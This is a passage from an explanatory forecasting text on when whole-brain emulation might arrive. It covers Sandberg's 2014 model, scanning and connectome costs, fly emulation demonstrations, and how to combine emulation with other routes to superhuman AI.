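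A forecaster who takes the starting date from a trend should also avoid counting the same acceleration twice. The time horizons and ECI scores of 2025 and 2026 already reflect the help that AI gave researchers in those years. Extending those trends assumes that progress continues at the same pace, so only a further increase in pace should make the date earlier.

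## Estimating arrival by whole-brain emulation from its requirements

Forecasters estimate when whole-brain emulation will arrive by estimating when each of its requirements will be met, because emulation, unlike neural networks, has no rising score to extrapolate. Sandberg's 2014 model gives a conditional median of 2064. Later authors quote this date, which depends heavily on the future price of computing.

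### What the 2008 roadmap requires

Sandberg took his requirements from the roadmap he and Bostrom wrote after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They describe three stages: scanning, translation and simulation. To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it, cut it into thin slices and image them, most likely with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. The workshop's participants thought following them would require a resolution of 5 by 5 nanometres in slices 50 nanometres thick.

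In the translation stage, software lines up the slices, traces every cell through them, finds the synapses and estimates how each part behaves. Images of a whole brain would fill about a billion terabytes, 100,000 times the memory needed for a model of its electrical activity, so the software would have to reduce the images to traced structures as it works. Images alone also may not show how a synapse behaves, because an electron microscope shows shapes well but chemistry poorly. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing this on a piece of nervous tissue whose behaviour researchers already know.

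In the simulation stage, the finished brain model also needs a virtual environment. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that one convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what the brain model itself is likely to need.

Buyers of ordinary computers and games pay for faster hardware, and research grants pay for better microscopes. But hardly anyone outside emulation needs to process a whole brain's worth of tissue or work out the function of every cell from its image. Sandberg and Bostrom consider these specialised tasks the hardest to forecast, because few researchers work on them. They therefore gave years only for the hardware, not for scanning or translation. Their roadmap also has no 50% date for emulation as a whole.

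### Computing demand at each level of detail

The hardware an emulation needs depends on how finely it has to model the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that finer processes stop mattering at some level of detail, just as a programmer can copy a computer's logic without modelling its electric currents. Emulation may be impossible if the brain has no such level. The computing demand is roughly the number of parts modelled, times the operations needed to update each part, times the updates per second. A model of the brain's electrophysiology has 10^15 small sections of nerve cells, each taking about 1,000 operations per update, with 10,000 updates per second, so it needs about 10^22 FLOP/s.

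The years in the table are the earliest in which a million dollars would buy enough processing power. Sandberg and Bostrom used two trends in processing power per dollar. The fast trend, from supercomputers, is tenfold growth every 3.7 years, and the slow trend, from ordinary computers, is tenfold growth every 6.4 years.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Processing (FLOP/s) | Fast trend | Slow trend |
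|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also small molecules such as neurotransmitters | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
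| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

A project with a billion dollars could buy the same hardware 11 years earlier on the fast trend and 19 years earlier on the slow one. The roadmap also lists the years in which a million dollars would buy enough memory, such as 2029 for level 6. These memory dates are earlier than the processing dates at most levels.

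The figure for level 4 looks too low, because the roadmap's own inputs of 10^15 connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 updates per second multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s. Correcting the figure would add four to six years to that row.

Most workshop participants expected emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. On the slow trend, the estimates for levels 4 and 6 are 45 years apart, which is more than the difference between most published forecasts, so it matters a lot how much of the brain's detail an emulation must include, which is still unknown.

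The slow trend has been more accurate so far. On the fast trend, a million dollars should have bought 10^18 FLOP/s by 2019, but even Fugaku, the world's fastest computer in 2021, reached only half that. At Cotra's projected 2025 price, a million dollars buys 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s for three years, compared with 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s on the slow trend.

Sandberg and Bostrom's rough conclusion was that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. On the slow trend, meeting that date requires a budget near a billion dollars, which moves the estimate from 2068 to 2049. Scanning and translation, which the table doesn't cover, would also have to be ready by then.

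### The variables in Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg extended this method to all the requirements and replaced single values with random ones. Each run of his model draws a value for every uncertain quantity and calculates the year of arrival. After many runs, the spread of years shows how the separate uncertainties combine. The model draws six quantities:

| Quantity | How the model draws it |
|---|---|
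| Required resolution | Around detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level; this sets the computing demand |
| Budget for the computer | Between $1 million and $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | An S-shaped curve fitted to a random resampling of past prices |
| Start of serious scanning research | Some time in the 30 years after 2014 |
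| Scanning time | About 10 years after that start, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Neuroscience time | Counted from the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 |

The program resamples a set of past computers by picking as many entries at random as the set contains, so that some appear twice and others not at all. It then fits a curve that rises steeply and later levels off. Each run therefore produces its own projection of future computing, with its own maximum.

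Sandberg based the scanning time on large engineering projects such as mapping the human genome. The program draws this time from a normal distribution that gives a negative value in 16% of draws, and it drops the minus sign. This and the late start make scanning finish around 2041 on average, if every starting year is equally likely.

Neuroscience here means the knowledge needed to turn a scan into a working model. Sandberg calls it the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can tell which past projects it resembles until much of the work is done.

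The year of arrival then follows from two rules:

hardware date = first year in which computing power per dollar × budget reaches the computing demand

arrival = latest of the hardware date, the scanning date and the neuroscience date

### One draw by hand

Suppose that a run draws a budget of $100 million and level 5, at which the emulation needs 10^22 FLOP/s. The roadmap's slow trend can stand in for the fitted curve. On that trend, $1 million buys enough hardware in 2068, and a budget 100 times larger brings the date forward by 12.8 years, to 2055. If research starts in 2029 and takes 12 years for scanning and 20 for neuroscience, those dates are 2041 and 2049. Emulation arrives in 2055, the latest of the three dates, when the project can afford exactly one copy.

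With the fast trend and the other values unchanged, the hardware date becomes 2026. Neuroscience is now the last requirement to be met, and emulation arrives in 2049. After those 23 more years of growth, computing power per dollar is about two million times what the project needed, so the same $100 million would run about two million copies at once, at about $50 each.

In a third run, the sampled curve might level off when $100 million still buys only a tenth of the required hardware. Emulation never arrives in that run, however much scanning and neuroscience advance.

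### What the 100,000 runs show

Emulation arrives before 2040 in only 1.9% of all runs, or 2.4% of the runs in which it ever arrives. Hardware is the last requirement to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Those shares must refer to the successful runs only. Sandberg repeated the exercise with an older set of computer prices, and there hardware came last in 32% of scenarios although in 51% it never became good enough. Both cannot be shares of all runs. Recalculating the figures for all runs gives a more consistent picture:

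| Outcome | Newer price data | Older price data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Emulation arrives, hardware last | 45% | 16% |
| Emulation arrives, neuroscience last | 28% | 25% |
| Emulation arrives, scanning last | 6% | 8% |

Hardware determines the outcome in about two thirds of the runs with either data set. It appears less important with the older data only because most runs with a hardware problem end without an emulation and so are not counted.

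The low share for scanning, 8%, follows largely from Sandberg's inputs. He gave scanning a short time with little spread and neuroscience a spread three times as wide, so scanning rarely finishes last. He says the model mostly combines his own guesses. The 8% is therefore weak evidence that scanning will be easy.

How much warning people get also depends on which requirement is met last. If it is hardware, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and will be waiting for more powerful computers. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so on the roadmap's trends the hardware for a mouse arrives 11 to 19 years before the hardware for a person. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come after a long period without visible progress,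 when few people still follow the field. In the most extreme of these runs, a million dollars pays for more than 10^16 emulations, though Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take such cases.

Physics gives a reason to share that doubt. The 90% range for computing power per dollar in 2100 runs from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3 × 10^46 MIPS (million instructions per second). A dollar's worth of computer would have to weigh hundreds of kilograms and run at an absolute quantum-mechanical limit cited by Sandberg to reach the top figure.

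### How the price of computing moves the date

Sandberg published results for three versions of the computing curve. The main one uses data that Koh and Magee published in 2006, and the second uses data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. In the third, computing power grows exponentially without levelling off.

| Computing curve | Chance that emulation ever arrives | 25% year, if it arrives | Median, if it arrives | 75% year, if it arrives |
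|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, newer data | 80% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| S-curve, older data | 49% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
| Pure exponential | 100% | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

If emulation arrives at all, the older data also give a 10% chance that it does so before 2040, four times as high as in the main version. Including the runs in which it never arrives, the chance is 4.9%, compared with 1.9% in the main version. The older data therefore imply a higher chance of emulation in the next few decades but a lower chance in the long run.

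The exponential version removes the limit on computing, which makes emulation certain to arrive eventually, given the model's other assumptions, but delays the median by 51 years. This is because a single exponential has to fit the whole history of computing, including the slow decades, so it grows more slowly than prices have improved since about 2000. An S-curve can follow the recent speed-up and then level off. Over this century, the speed of the trend therefore matters more than whether it levels off. A forecaster could fit a faster exponential to recent data only, but Sandberg points out that one can get almost any date by choosing where the recent period begins.

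### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about a society of emulations, reviewed the first version of the paper on his blog, Overcoming Bias. That version used the older data and gave the median of 2059. He praised the attempt but objected that, in Sandberg's scenarios, the cost of computing stopped falling around 2040 relative to the most money an emulation project could ever have. In many runs, producing a mind in a body, with proteins that evolution has hardly optimised, would then always be cheaper than computing one on manufactured hardware, which Hanson found "crazy implausible". He added that a project budget that never grows implies an end to economic growth.

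Sandberg's later version addresses part of this criticism. Sandberg now reports how many runs fail for lack of hardware, which Hanson had said was missing, adds the exponential curve, and concedes that a rich enough civilisation might pay for any amount of computing. The newer data also raise the median computing power per dollar in 2100 by a factor of tens of billions, which is why the share of failed runs falls from 51% to 20%. But the main results still use a curve that levels off, and the budget is still capped at a billion dollars.

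A growing budget would change the "never" runs more than the dates. If budgets grew 3% a year, they would be 4.4 times as large after 50 years, but on the roadmap's trends this would bring the hardware date forward by only two to four years. Once the price of computing stopped falling, budgets would still grow tenfold every 78 years, so a project that fell short by a factor of 1,000 would succeed after about 230 years. Hanson is therefore right that the 20% should not count as "never", but those runs are still failures for anyone planning for this century.

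The upper limit of $1 billion matters more. AI companies already spend about that much on a single training run. A project with $100 billion could buy its hardware 7 to 13 years earlier than one with $1 billion.

### A possible error in the units

Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS (10^33 instructions per second), which he says is roughly the protein level. The roadmap puts the protein level at 10^26 FLOP/s, ten million times lower, so anyone reusing the model should check Sandberg's figure first.

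Part of the gap could be deliberate. Instructions and floating-point operations differ, and according to the roadmap, FLOP/s had grown more slowly than MIPS in past computers, so converting between them could raise the number. But if the model used the roadmap's FLOP/s figures as MIPS, its computing requirement was a million times too high, and its hardware dates were 22 to 38 years too late on the roadmap's trends. Correcting this would move the median earlier by less than that, because scanning and neuroscience would take as long as before, and neuroscience would become the usual bottleneck.

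### Requirements the model leaves out

Some omissions make Sandberg's dates too early. He calculated the emulations' energy use but did not factor it into the dates. Most of the emulations need far more energy than a living brain, and a few need more than the world's current electricity production, so a project that could afford the computer might not be able to power it.

Other assumptions make the dates too late. The model requires the emulation to think at human speed. At a thousandth of that speed, it would need a thousandth of the hardware, which a project could afford 11 to 19 years earlier. Such an emulation would prove that the method works, but it would take nearly three years to live through one day, so it would not be a useful worker.

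Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues more generally that most forecasts of emulation cover only part of the network of technologies it depends on, and that the neglected part may contain the slowest one. Emulation can't arrive until every required technology is ready, so adding a requirement can delay the forecast date but never bring it forward. For example, if a fourth technology has an independent 80% chance of being ready by 2064, the conditional chance of emulation by then falls from 50% to 40%. With two such technologies, it falls to 32%.

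### Eth and colleagues' assessment for 2063

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, asked whether emulation is plausible by 2063. They name the same three stages as the roadmap but count the simulated body and environment as a fourth requirement. They were most uncertain about whether engineers can build tiny probes that record data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation will become cooperative or competitive. They constructed four scenarios from these two uncertainties. In the scenario they considered most likely, emulation exists by 2063 and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

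Eth and colleagues' result is less similar to Sandberg's median of 2064 than the years suggest. They identified the most likely of four scenarios, which can have a probability well below 50%, so their result is not a median. Sandberg's overall chance of emulation by 2063 is about 38% when the runs in which it never arrives are included.

In most of Sandberg's runs, computing power is the last requirement to be met, whereas Eth and colleagues are more concerned about recording from living tissue. The roadmap concentrates on slicing a preserved brain because Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scanning a living one would be much harder. If slices do not show how synapses behave, emulation may also need probes that record from living tissue, and cheaper computing would then do little to bring it closer.

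### How the 2064 figure gets misreported

Sandberg's 2014 paper estimates a probability of about 50% that emulation will arrive by 2064, if it ever arrives. In their review of AGI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues mistakenly attribute this figure to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap and leave out the condition. Language models did the primary drafting of the review, and the human researchers who checked its facts missed the mistake.

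Dropping the condition raises the probability from 40% to 50%. Crediting the wrong source can also mislead, because a reader who finds 2064 under both titles might think that two independent estimates agree. The roadmap contains no such estimate, and the 2014 model uses the roadmap's computing requirements.

Presenting the 50% as Sandberg's personal confidence would be equally wrong. He says readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", and he refuses to estimate the probability that scans cannot be turned into working models. An accurate citation would name version 1.2 of his 2014 model and give both the condition and the share of runs without an emulation. The version number matters because the first version gave 2059, a date Hanson's review still quotes.

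## Updating the emulation estimate with present scanning and modelling results

Sandberg's 2014 model relies on guesses about how long scanning and neuroscience will take. Since then, researchers have mapped the wiring of an entire fly brain and recorded most of the neurons in a zebrafish larva at once. Scanning looks cheaper than it did in 2014, but turning a scan into a working brain looks no easier. Computing power was the last requirement to arrive in most of Sandberg's successful runs, but the newer results suggest that data about living neurons will arrive last.

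### Progress in five species

Zanichelli and colleagues split emulation into three tasks: recording activity in a living brain, mapping its wiring after death (the map is called a connectome), and building a model from both kinds of data.

| Species (neurons) | Recording | Wiring | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* (300) | About half the neurons, 1.7 readings a second, 16 minutes per worm | Complete; about ten maps | 136 neurons in a simulated body that crawls in a zigzag |
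| Zebrafish larva (100,000) | Over 70,000 neurons, one reading a second, two hours | Whole brain imaged; error correction unfinished | Single circuits, such as one that controls eye position |
| Fruit fly (140,000 in the brain) | Whole brain, but too coarsely to separate every cell | Complete for a female brain and for a male's brain and nerve cord | Whole brain with simplified neurons; tested on feeding and grooming |
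| Mouse (70 million) | Up to a million neurons near the surface, two readings a second | One cubic millimetre (0.2%), mostly uncorrected | One column of visual cortex, with 52,000 detailed neurons |
| Human (86 billion) | Up to about 100 neurons, 10 to 20 minutes during surgery | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | All neurons in simplified form, with inferred wiring |

Nobody has yet recorded 90% of an animal's neurons at once, which is the threshold Zanichelli and colleagues set for a whole-brain recording. Most animal recordings track calcium, which rises when a neuron fires but too slowly to show each signal. Some fly neurons can fire more than 200 times a second. A faster method, which detects voltage, has covered a quarter to a third of the brain at about 200 readings a second, but only in one larval fish.

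Wiring is furthest ahead because dead tissue keeps still, and researchers can take as long as they need to image it.

### Why nobody has emulated the worm

Researchers published the first worm connectome in 1986. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, notes in his essay for Asimov Press that a 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The worm has only 300, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain why nobody has emulated it.

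A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to its inputs. Direct electrical measurements exist for only a few worm neurons. In the 136-neuron model in the table, five neurons were checked against such measurements, and the properties of the rest were inferred from similar cells.

Many of the worm's signals also bypass its wiring. It produces over 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift from one neuron to others it doesn't touch. In a 2023 experiment, researchers activated neurons with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

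Some researchers train a neural network to predict the worm's activity from past recordings instead of modelling its biology. With data from 284 worms, such networks could predict about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Doubling the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. If the range of the predictions grows by the same factor as the error shrinks, predicting nine times as far ahead, or about two minutes, would take about five doublings (ln 9 ÷ ln 1.57 = 4.9), or roughly 8,400 worms. The network would still not simulate the worm's body or senses.

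After forty years, nobody has turned the simplest connectome, the worm's, into a working simulated animal. Zanichelli and colleagues blame the tools and the organisation of the research, although a pessimist could conclude that a connectome is of little use. Nobody could control worm neurons with light until 2005, and no institution has brought all the necessary specialists together. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The worm is also a difficult first case because many of its neurons send graded signals instead of the all-or-nothing spikes that most brain models assume.

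In 2023 a group proposed an experiment that could help settle this. It would systematically measure the response of every worm neuron, which would take thousands of hours. If a well-funded project took these measurements and still could not reproduce the worm's behaviour, the pessimist's case would be much stronger.

### Data as the bottleneck

Even a simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 parameters, such as the strength of each connection and how fast the cell recovers after firing. At 10,000 per neuron, a model of the human brain would have almost 10^15 parameters, and researchers would have to measure or guess each one.

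Neural recording has improved quickly, but from a very low base. In the 1980s, electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 readings a second. Present methods take about a million readings a second. Schons puts the requirement for recording a full brain at 200 readings a second from every neuron, which is 1.4 × 10^10 readings a second for a mouse and 1.7 × 10^13 for a human. The thousandfold gain over forty years amounts to one doubling every four years. At that pace, full recording of a mouse brain is 55 years away and of a human brain 96 years away.

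Physical limits will probably end the trend sooner. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can't distinguish individual cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that no one will ever be able to record every neuron in a human brain individually.

They propose to get around this by using small animals. Researchers would record neural activity in a fish or fly, map the same animal's brain, and learn how a neuron's shape and molecules predict its behaviour. They would then apply those rules to mammals that they can only scan. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Every estimate for a mouse or human emulation depends on it, so a forecaster should state an explicit probability that it will work.

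### The price of a connectome

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100, a figure that Schons applies to fruit flies and the 2025 report to zebrafish larvae. Mammalian neurons are larger and have more branches, and correcting the map of a single rodent neuron costs about $1,000. Schons calculates how far the price must fall for a whole connectome to cost around a billion dollars:

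| Connectome | Neurons | Price per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worm | 300 | $16,500 | $5 million |
| Fly at recent prices | 140,000 | $100 | $14 million |
| Mouse, correction alone | 70 million | $1,000 | $70 billion |
| Mouse, target | 70 million | $10 | $0.7 billion |
| Human, target | 86 billion | $0.01 | $0.9 billion |

The price fell 165-fold between 1986 and about 2024, halving roughly every five years. If rodent prices fell at the same rate from $1,000, they would reach $10 around 2060 and $0.01 around 2110. Earlier dates require the price to fall much faster than it has so far.

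Most of the money pays for proofreading. The tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find these errors. The connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, published in September 2026, took 44 person-years of proofreading, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). That is about half an hour for each of its 166,700 neurons. A large neuron from a mouse's cortex can take 40 hours.

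Three recent methods reduce this work:

- **Automated proofreading.** Google's PATHFINDER generates many possible ways to join the fragments, and a second network judges which of them look like real neurons. Its developers report that people can proofread 84 times as much tissue with it. So far this result comes from a preprint and from high-quality images.
- **Protein barcodes.** The non-profit E11 Bio uses viruses to make each mouse neuron produce its own combination of 18 marker proteins. Antibodies make the markers visible, so software can match two fragments of a cell across a gap. In a small piece of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single-colour method. The viruses have to reach living neurons, so the method would not work on a donated human brain.
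- **Expansion microscopy.** A swelling polymer enlarges the tissue, so a light microscope can resolve synapses that would otherwise require an electron microscope. It can also show which proteins a synapse contains, which may help to predict the synapse's behaviour.

An 84-fold saving would cut the cost of proofreading from $1,000 to about $12 per mouse neuron. A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, or about $4 per neuron. The total would be $16 per neuron, or $1.1 billion for the whole brain, so the mouse target is achievable if PATHFINDER performs as well on other data.

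In one test of expansion microscopy, a microscope took 6.5 hours to image a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex. At that speed, about 70 microscopes running day and night would still need five years to image a whole mouse brain.

The human target is much further off. Even assuming that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic, Schons expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion at present equipment prices. That is over a dollar per neuron, more than 100 times the target cost. Imaging the brain with electron microscopes would take about 30,000 machines a decade. The images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least an eighth of the world's digital storage in 2025, although compression could shrink them about 128-fold.

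### Computing needs at human scale

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of two kinds of model neuron. A point neuron treats the whole cell as a single unit, while a five-compartment neuron divides it into five connected parts, each with its own voltage. They estimate that one mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes. If the ends of these ranges correspond to the two kinds, and human neurons need as much as mouse neurons, multiplying by the human brain's 86 billion neurons gives the first two rows below.

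| Human-scale model | Processing (FLOP/s) | Memory (petabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Point neurons | 2.6 × 10^16 | 1.3 |
| Five-compartment neurons | 3.4 × 10^17 | 2.6 |
| Schons's simplest model | 10^19 | 1 to 3 |
| 2008 roadmap, detailed electrophysiology | 10^22 | 10 |

Schons's memory figure agrees with the first two rows, but his processing figure is 30 to 400 times higher. It is also about twelve times higher than his upper estimate for a single neuron implies, so it may include a margin for inefficiency. He expects his model to need about 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), a seventh of the number of chips in the 2025-sized training run described earlier.

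Developers already own enough hardware to run any of the first three models. The roadmap's model would need 1,000 times Schons's figure, or about 20 million GPUs. Hardware has therefore stopped limiting emulation only if simple neuron models are accurate enough, and nobody knows yet whether they are.

In the largest test so far, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 GPUs in 2024. The simulation ran at about 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The processors spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another. The researchers estimated the wiring from brain scans at three-millimetre resolution and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. They also adjusted the model until its activity resembled a real brain scan. Their work shows that a computer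 can handle a network of this size, but it is not evidence that the network works like a brain.

### Learning over hours and days

A connectome records the connections an animal had when it died, but not the rules by which experience strengthens, weakens or removes them. Without those rules, an emulation might see, move and answer questions, but it could not form lasting memories, so it could not learn a job or carry out a research project.

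The rules by which synapses change during learning are hard to measure. Mapping synapses with an electron microscope destroys the brain, so nobody can map the same brain before and after it learns. Recording neural activity leaves the animal alive but rarely lasts long enough. One of the longest recordings in flies followed a few neurons for a week, with 30 seconds of imaging every five minutes.

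Slow learning may also require more detail than fast behaviour. When a zebrafish larva learns to ignore a harmless stimulus for a long time, its neurons have to make new proteins. A model that tracks proteins needs ten million times as much processing power as Schons's model, according to the 2008 roadmap's figures. A simple rule might summarise the effect of the proteins without modelling them, but somebody has to discover it first.

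Testing candidate learning rules will also take time. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, simulating one day of learning would take four months. Researchers can test rules much faster in fly-sized models, but a rule that works in flies may not apply to the human cortex.

### The virtual flies of 2026

In 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced a fruit fly emulation that controls a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the simulated fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Eon called the system the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours.

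The brain model comes from a 2024 study by Philip Shiu and colleagues. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times one constant. No neuron fired until the researchers stimulated some of them. Even so, 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with experiments. This is good evidence that wiring alone explains much of how some fly circuits work, but the figure does not measure how well Eon's virtual fly behaves. Shiu now works for Eon and co-wrote the 2025 report, so its account of his model is not an independent assessment.

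Eon's new contribution was the link between brain and body, which it had not released when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* appeared. The original scan covered only the brain. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, Eon could not trace the real motor neurons and instead connected brain signals to movement patterns in the body model. The simulated fly also cannot form long-term memories.

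The male connectome of September 2026 fills part of this gap because it includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the body. Within days, a graduate student used the connectome to fly a virtual insect around Minecraft, with GPT-6 Astra's help. 新智元 took this as a sign that whole-brain emulation was becoming possible as a personal project.

The neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault (2026) argues in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that running a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome remains a research problem. Most of the demonstrations whose source code he could find did not run the full loop. The fly in his title had learned a single track of a rhythm game and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and the connectome then contributed little.

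Eon also plans to emulate a mouse within two years. But the main American programme aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, so Eon would have to infer most of the wiring, as the Fudan group did for the human brain.

### Schons's dates

Schons gives dates for three stages. He bases the first on expert interviews and trends, and calls the other two optimistic:

| Emulation | Date | Cost | With his error bars |
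|---|---|---|---|
| Fish larva or fly | 2029 to 2034 | About $100 million | None given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten more years; ten times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years; ten times the cost |

The mouse and human dates hold only if the first stage succeeds. The human budget looks low compared with his own estimate of $100 billion for the first connectome, so he seems to assume that equipment will become cheaper.

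The error bars on the late-2040s estimate extend only towards later years, so a forecast should not use it as a median. One way to convert the estimate is to assign a cumulative probability of 10% to 2048 and 90% to 2098, the end of the error bars. Linear interpolation then gives a median of 2073, the same year as the Metaculus forecast and nine years after the conditional median of Sandberg's model. If the first stage has an 80% chance of success, the overall median moves to about 2081. The 80% and the percentiles are illustrative, since Schons gives no probabilities.

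A sceptic can reasonably choose later dates. Someone who doubts that researchers will learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure can rely only on the recording trend, which reaches a human brain after 2120, if physics allows it. Schons himself doubts that AI will speed up the whole process much, because many steps involve handling tissue and take as long as the chemistry requires.

He also expects the first emulations to be generic brains, without any particular person's memories or personality, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. Such an emulation might have to learn language and a profession much as a child does, which would take years at human speed and would be impossible without the missing learning rules. The first human emulation would therefore arrive earlier than the first copy of an expert who can start work immediately.

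## Combining the routes into one estimate

An emulation isn't possible until the last of its requirements is met, but superhuman AI needs only one route to succeed. The combined estimate is therefore the distribution of the earliest arrival date among the routes. Its median can't be later than the median for any single route.

### From three distributions to one

A forecaster can combine the routes in four steps:

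1. Define one event for all routes, such as the arrival of the first superintelligent machine.
2. For each route, estimate the chance that it produces such a machine by each year if the other routes fail. Include the chance that it never does.
3. Assign hybrids and brain-inspired systems to one route each, so that no machine counts twice.
4. Calculate the chance that at least one route has succeeded by each year.

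If the routes are independent, the fourth step is to multiply the chances that each route has *not* succeeded by year T and subtract the result from one:

P(at least one by T) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

Suppose that the chance of superhuman AI by 2050 is 40% for neural networks, 20% for emulation and 2% for symbolic AI. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. The combined chance is 1 − 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.98, or about 53%. Adding the three would give 62%, which is too high because it double-counts futures in which two routes succeed.

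Without emulation, the total would be 41%, so emulation adds 12 percentage points. Its 20% chance would add only 4 points if networks had an 80% chance instead of 40%, because the more likely one route is to succeed, the less the others add to the total.

### Which route comes first

To find each route's chance of being first, the forecaster has to divide the years into periods. The left half of this table spreads the same invented chances over three periods, and the right half gives the result:

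| Period | Networks arrive | Emulation arrives | Symbolic AI arrives | Networks first | Emulation first | Symbolic AI first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2031–2040 | 18% | 5% | 1% | 17.5% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 2041–2050 | 12% | 15% | 1% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 0.6% |
| Total by 2050 | 40% | 20% | 2% | 37.8% | 13.8% | 1.4% |

Each figure on the right is the chance that the route arrives in that period, multiplied by the chance that neither of the others has arrived by the middle of it. Emulation has a 15% chance of arriving in the 2040s. The chance that networks have not arrived by the middle of that decade is 66%, and the chance that symbolic AI has not is 98.5%, so emulation's chance of arriving first in the 2040s is 0.15 × 0.66 × 0.985, or 9.8%. Emulation is more likely than networks to arrive in that decade, but slightly less likely to arrive first,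 because networks may well have arrived already.

The three totals on the right add up to 53%, as they should. The combined median is about 2049, although no single route reaches 50% by 2050. The estimate for emulation is high. Emulation comes first in 26% of the cases in which any route succeeds by 2050, whereas Metaculus forecasters gave it a 1.3% chance of being the first route to human-level AI.

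### Common errors

Most expert surveys already cover every route, so adding a separate estimate for one route counts it twice. Combining the 50% chance by 2047 from the 2023 AI Impacts survey with a 20% chance for emulation would give 60%, but respondents who thought emulation could work had already included it. A survey date works better as a check on the total from combining separate estimates for each route.

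A similar mistake is to count two forecasts of the same route as separate routes. If a computing-power model and a time-horizon trend each give neural networks a 40% chance by some year, the forecaster should average them, which gives 40%. The formula for combining routes would wrongly give 64%.

Mixing human-level and superhuman targets can cause a larger error. For example, somebody might take the 20% for emulation from Sandberg's model, which gives about that overall chance by 2053, but only for a human-level emulation. If making that emulation superhuman took ten more years, the right figure for 2050 would be the chance of a human-level emulation by 2040, which is 1.9%. The combined total would then fall from 53% to 42%.

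Published reviews also confuse targets. Sarma and colleagues write that the survey date of 2116 for the full automation of labour reflects economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question was only about feasibility. A reader relying on the review would take 2116 as an adoption date and might wrongly subtract a delay from it to estimate when the technology will be feasible.

The third common error is to drop the condition "if it ever arrives" from a forecast for emulation. With the older price data, Sandberg's model gives emulation a 50% chance of arriving by 2059 if it ever arrives, but about 25% overall. If neural networks had a 60% chance by then, the combined total would be 80% with the conditional figure and 70% with the overall figure, which is the correct one to use.

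### Shared causes

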